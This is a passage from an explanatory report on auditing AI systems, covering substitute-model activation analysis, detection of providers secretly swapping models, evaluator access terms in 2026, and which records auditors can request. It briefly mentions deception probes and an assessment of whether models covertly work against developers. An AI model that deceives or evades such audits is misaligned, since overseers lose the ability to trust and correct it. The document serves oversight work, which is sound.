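Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that each position is right for some questions. Queries are enough to measure a gap in average predictions, but a single prediction doesn't reveal which input produced it. Internal access may help only modestly in detecting lies. Goyal and colleagues cite another study in which white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones. If the regulator wanted to know whether the assistant steers clients towards the fund, thousands of test conversations would be better evidence than one set of activations. But the regulator asked about one past answer, and the assistant's behaviour alone can't settle that question.

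### Using a substitute model

When the developer withholds the weights, an auditor might run the conversation through an open model and read that model's activations instead. This is informative about the developer's model only to the extent that both models represent the text similarly.

Researchers usually measure such similarity by checking, across many texts, whether those that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in the other's. The similarity can be high even when the coordinates differ. High similarity would support a broad claim, such as that both models separate investment advice from recipes. But because the measure is an average over many texts, it can't establish how the closed model represented one fund in one answer.

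Matching outputs are even weaker evidence. Two toy models, A and B, each compute two hidden units and subtract the second from the first. In A, the units are max(0, x) and max(0, −x). In B, they are max(0, x + 10) and a constant 10. For x > −10, both models output x, but their hidden units have different values.

| Input x | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
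| 3 | (3, 0) | (13, 10) | 3 | 3 |
| −3 | (0, 3) | (7, 10) | −3 | −3 |
| −12 | (0, 12) | (0, 10) | −12 | −10 |

A and B give identical outputs for every input of −10 or above. In A, the first unit is active only when the input is positive, so a probe could use it to detect positive inputs. The same probe applied to B would wrongly classify −3 as positive. An auditor who compared only the outputs for inputs above −10 could not detect this difference.

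In real models, too, a method that works on one model may not work on another. The prompt-recovery network of Nazir and colleagues transferred poorly to a model from another family. Even an earlier version of the same model can be a poor substitute. In the concept-erasure tests of Weng and colleagues, codes from the original Stable Diffusion worked as well as the edited model's own codes after one kind of edit, but much less well after another. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language model, so their scores don't show whether a probe would work on a different one.

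An auditor can measure the risk by treating a second open model as if it were closed. The auditor uses the substitute to predict the second model's activations, then checks the predictions using the second model's weights. If they are wrong, similar predictions about the closed model deserve little trust. Even if they are right, the closed model may differ, especially if its training was unusual.

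### Checking which model a service runs

An auditor who has the advertised model's weights can still reach the wrong conclusion if the service was running something else. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a provider might secretly substitute a cheaper model and how a customer might detect it. The paper evaluates detection by statistical tests on replies, by benchmark scores and by logprobs. In its scenarios, the provider may round the weights, send a random share of requests to another model, or try to evade the benchmark tests.

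A substitute model is much harder to detect when the provider sends it only some of the requests. Suppose the advertised model answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly and the substitute 60 per cent. If the provider replaces the model completely, accuracy drops by 20 points, which is two standard errors with about 16 questions. If the provider diverts a tenth of the requests, accuracy drops by only 2 points, and the auditor needs about 1,600 questions to reach the same confidence.

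*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for model substitution using individual improbable replies rather than a change in the average. Changes made by honest providers, such as adjusting the temperature (how random the replies are) or adding a default system prompt, mainly shift how typical the whole batch of replies is. A substitute model adds a few replies that remain improbable under the advertised model. The paper reports that its method detects low rates of substitution with few queries while controlling false alarms across a range of honest providers. Measuring how probable a reply is requires a trusted copy of the advertised model, so the method is easiest to use on open models.

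Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments as a more direct solution. These are protected areas of a processor that can sign a statement of what software they have loaded. If the statement includes a fingerprint of the weights, an auditor can compare it with the fingerprint of the model being audited. Security, speed and providers' willingness to adopt the hardware limit this approach. For images, the attribution tests described earlier serve a similar purpose.

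All these checks identify the model that is running now, but the regulator needs to know which model was running when the assistant recommended the fund. A signed record from that time would be more useful than any later test.

### What access auditors have in late 2026

Developers have recently begun to offer outside evaluators more than query access, but their published terms rarely include activations. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would assess its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the resources on offer, which vary with each assessment: model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with staff. The list does not include activations, though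 an assessor who could run a checkpoint with their own software could compute them.

The terms differ between the four organisations:

- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals, according to a summary of the agreements by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This almost certainly involves activations. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some.
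- METR will sample replies from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and read its records. Sampling replies does not by itself provide activations.
- Apollo Research will have selected models, checkpoints and training data for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning that users normally don't see) and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* doesn't mention activations and describes the access as not comparable to an employee's.

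OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI told critics that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. A developer could give any of these three reasons for refusing a request for activations.

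Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what they should see. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a contract, an auditor could obtain activations but be unable to publish them.

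Government bodies also depend partly on developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes the company's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these narrowly and that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger a report. A duty to report an incident also would not give a regulator the activations behind it.

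### What to request when inversion is the fallback

Inversion mostly makes up for missing records, many of which are small. The table gives their approximate sizes for a 4,096-token conversation with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and for one Stable Diffusion image.

| Record | What the auditor could then avoid | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Every token of the input and reply, including hidden instructions and reasoning | Recovering the prompt | 16 kilobytes |
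| The logprob of each token in the original reply | Trusting a rerun without a check | 16 kilobytes |
| Activations from the last layer at every position | Recovering the last hidden state from logprobs | 67 megabytes |
| Image prompt, guidance scale, sampler, number of steps and random seed | Guessing the settings | Under 1 kilobyte |
| The starting noise of the image | Inverting the image | 33 kilobytes |

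The auditor should first ask the developer to preserve the exact weights, since an update can make an accurate rerun impossible. The auditor should then ask for the token IDs, because software may split the same text into tokens in more than one way. A developer unwilling to release the weights could rerun the model on these tokens on its own computers while the auditor watches and checks that the rerun matches the original logprobs.

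For images, the auditor should ask for the starting noise as well as the seed, because different software can turn the same seed into different noise. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the auditor also needs that noise, or the exact software that produced it.

If the auditor can't get the weights or a supervised rerun, logged activations are the best thing to request. They take too much space to keep for every conversation, but a developer could save them for conversations that its monitoring systems flag. The auditor should ask for activations from an early layer and a late one. If the developer offers only logprobs, the auditor should ask for the same set of tokens at every position, with at least a hundred more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. A shorter list can still help the auditor check a guessed prompt.
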